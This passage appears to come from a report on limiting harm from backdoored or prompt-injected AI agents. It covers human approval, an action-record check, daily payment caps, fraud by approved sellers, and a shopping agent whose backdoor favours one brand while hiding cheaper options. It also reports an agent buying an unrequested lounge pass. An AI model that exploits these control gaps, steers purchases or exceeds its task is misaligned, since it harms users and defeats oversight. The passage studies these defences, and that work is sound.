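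Even at a 24.2% approval rate, an agent that made three such requests would have a 56% chance of getting at least one approved, if the decisions were independent. Staff who almost never see an attack would probably pay less attention than reviewers did in the test, where half of the requests were unsafe.

An automatic check worked better. It recorded which files the agent had used to make each new file and compared the result with the user's instruction. With one agent, it cut runs with an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless runs fell from 104 to 100. The test used prompt injection, not a backdoor, but a backdoored model could not easily mislead the check because it relies on a record of the agent's actions and not on the agent's own account. The check needs a complete record. When parts were missing and the system blocked every uncertain case, agents completed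 only 76.7% of harmless runs.

### Transferring money

A bank can restrict its agent to known payees and cap how much the agent may pay. If $D$ is the daily limit and staff check the payments every $t$ days, the most that a triggered agent can steal before a check is

$$L_{\max} = D\,t.$$

If a backdoored agent can spend at most $500 a day and its payments are checked weekly, it can lose at most $3,500 between checks. This holds only if the payment system enforces the limit and the agent cannot change it. A lower limit reduces the possible loss but blocks more legitimate payments.

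Approved payees can also be dishonest. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) lists twenty kinds of fraud against agents that spend money, and in six of them the seller is who it claims to be. Such a seller might deliver a real service but overcharge for it. A spending limit may also miss harm that involves no spending. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a free account that gives an agent new powers.

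Asking a person to confirm large transfers is reasonable, but asking them to confirm every payment often is not. Srivastava and Paul, who work for a company in this field, found that the median agent payment was $0.007 and estimated that one human review costs about $1, or 143 times as much. For payments that small, a cap on total spending makes more sense.

Shoppers may be more willing to confirm their purchases. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. Confirmation can fail here too. In Yan's study, 11 of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass that was not part of the task.

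### Choosing a worse pair of shoes

A shopping agent needs permission to search for shoes and buy them, and a backdoor that favours one brand needs no other permissions. Shi and colleagues state that Progent cannot stop an attacker from making an agent prefer one valid product over another. A list of approved sellers would not help if one of those sellers stocks the favoured brand.

Secure payment systems have the same gap. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user approves the request and then the cart, and finally signs for the payment. The signature shows that the user authorised the transaction, but it does not protect the earlier step in which the agent chose the product.

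Limits can still rule out the worst choices. A budget of $170 would have blocked the $690 sneakers in the experiment by Muhamed and colleagues, and a size rule would stop the agent from buying shoes that do not fit. Neither limit would stop it from choosing the brand the backdoor favours over an equally suitable, cheaper pair. A shopper asked to confirm that purchase would see the right size and an acceptable price, and would have no reason to refuse unless the screen also showed the cheaper pair. Something other than the agent must choose which alternatives to show, because the agent could leave the cheaper pair out.
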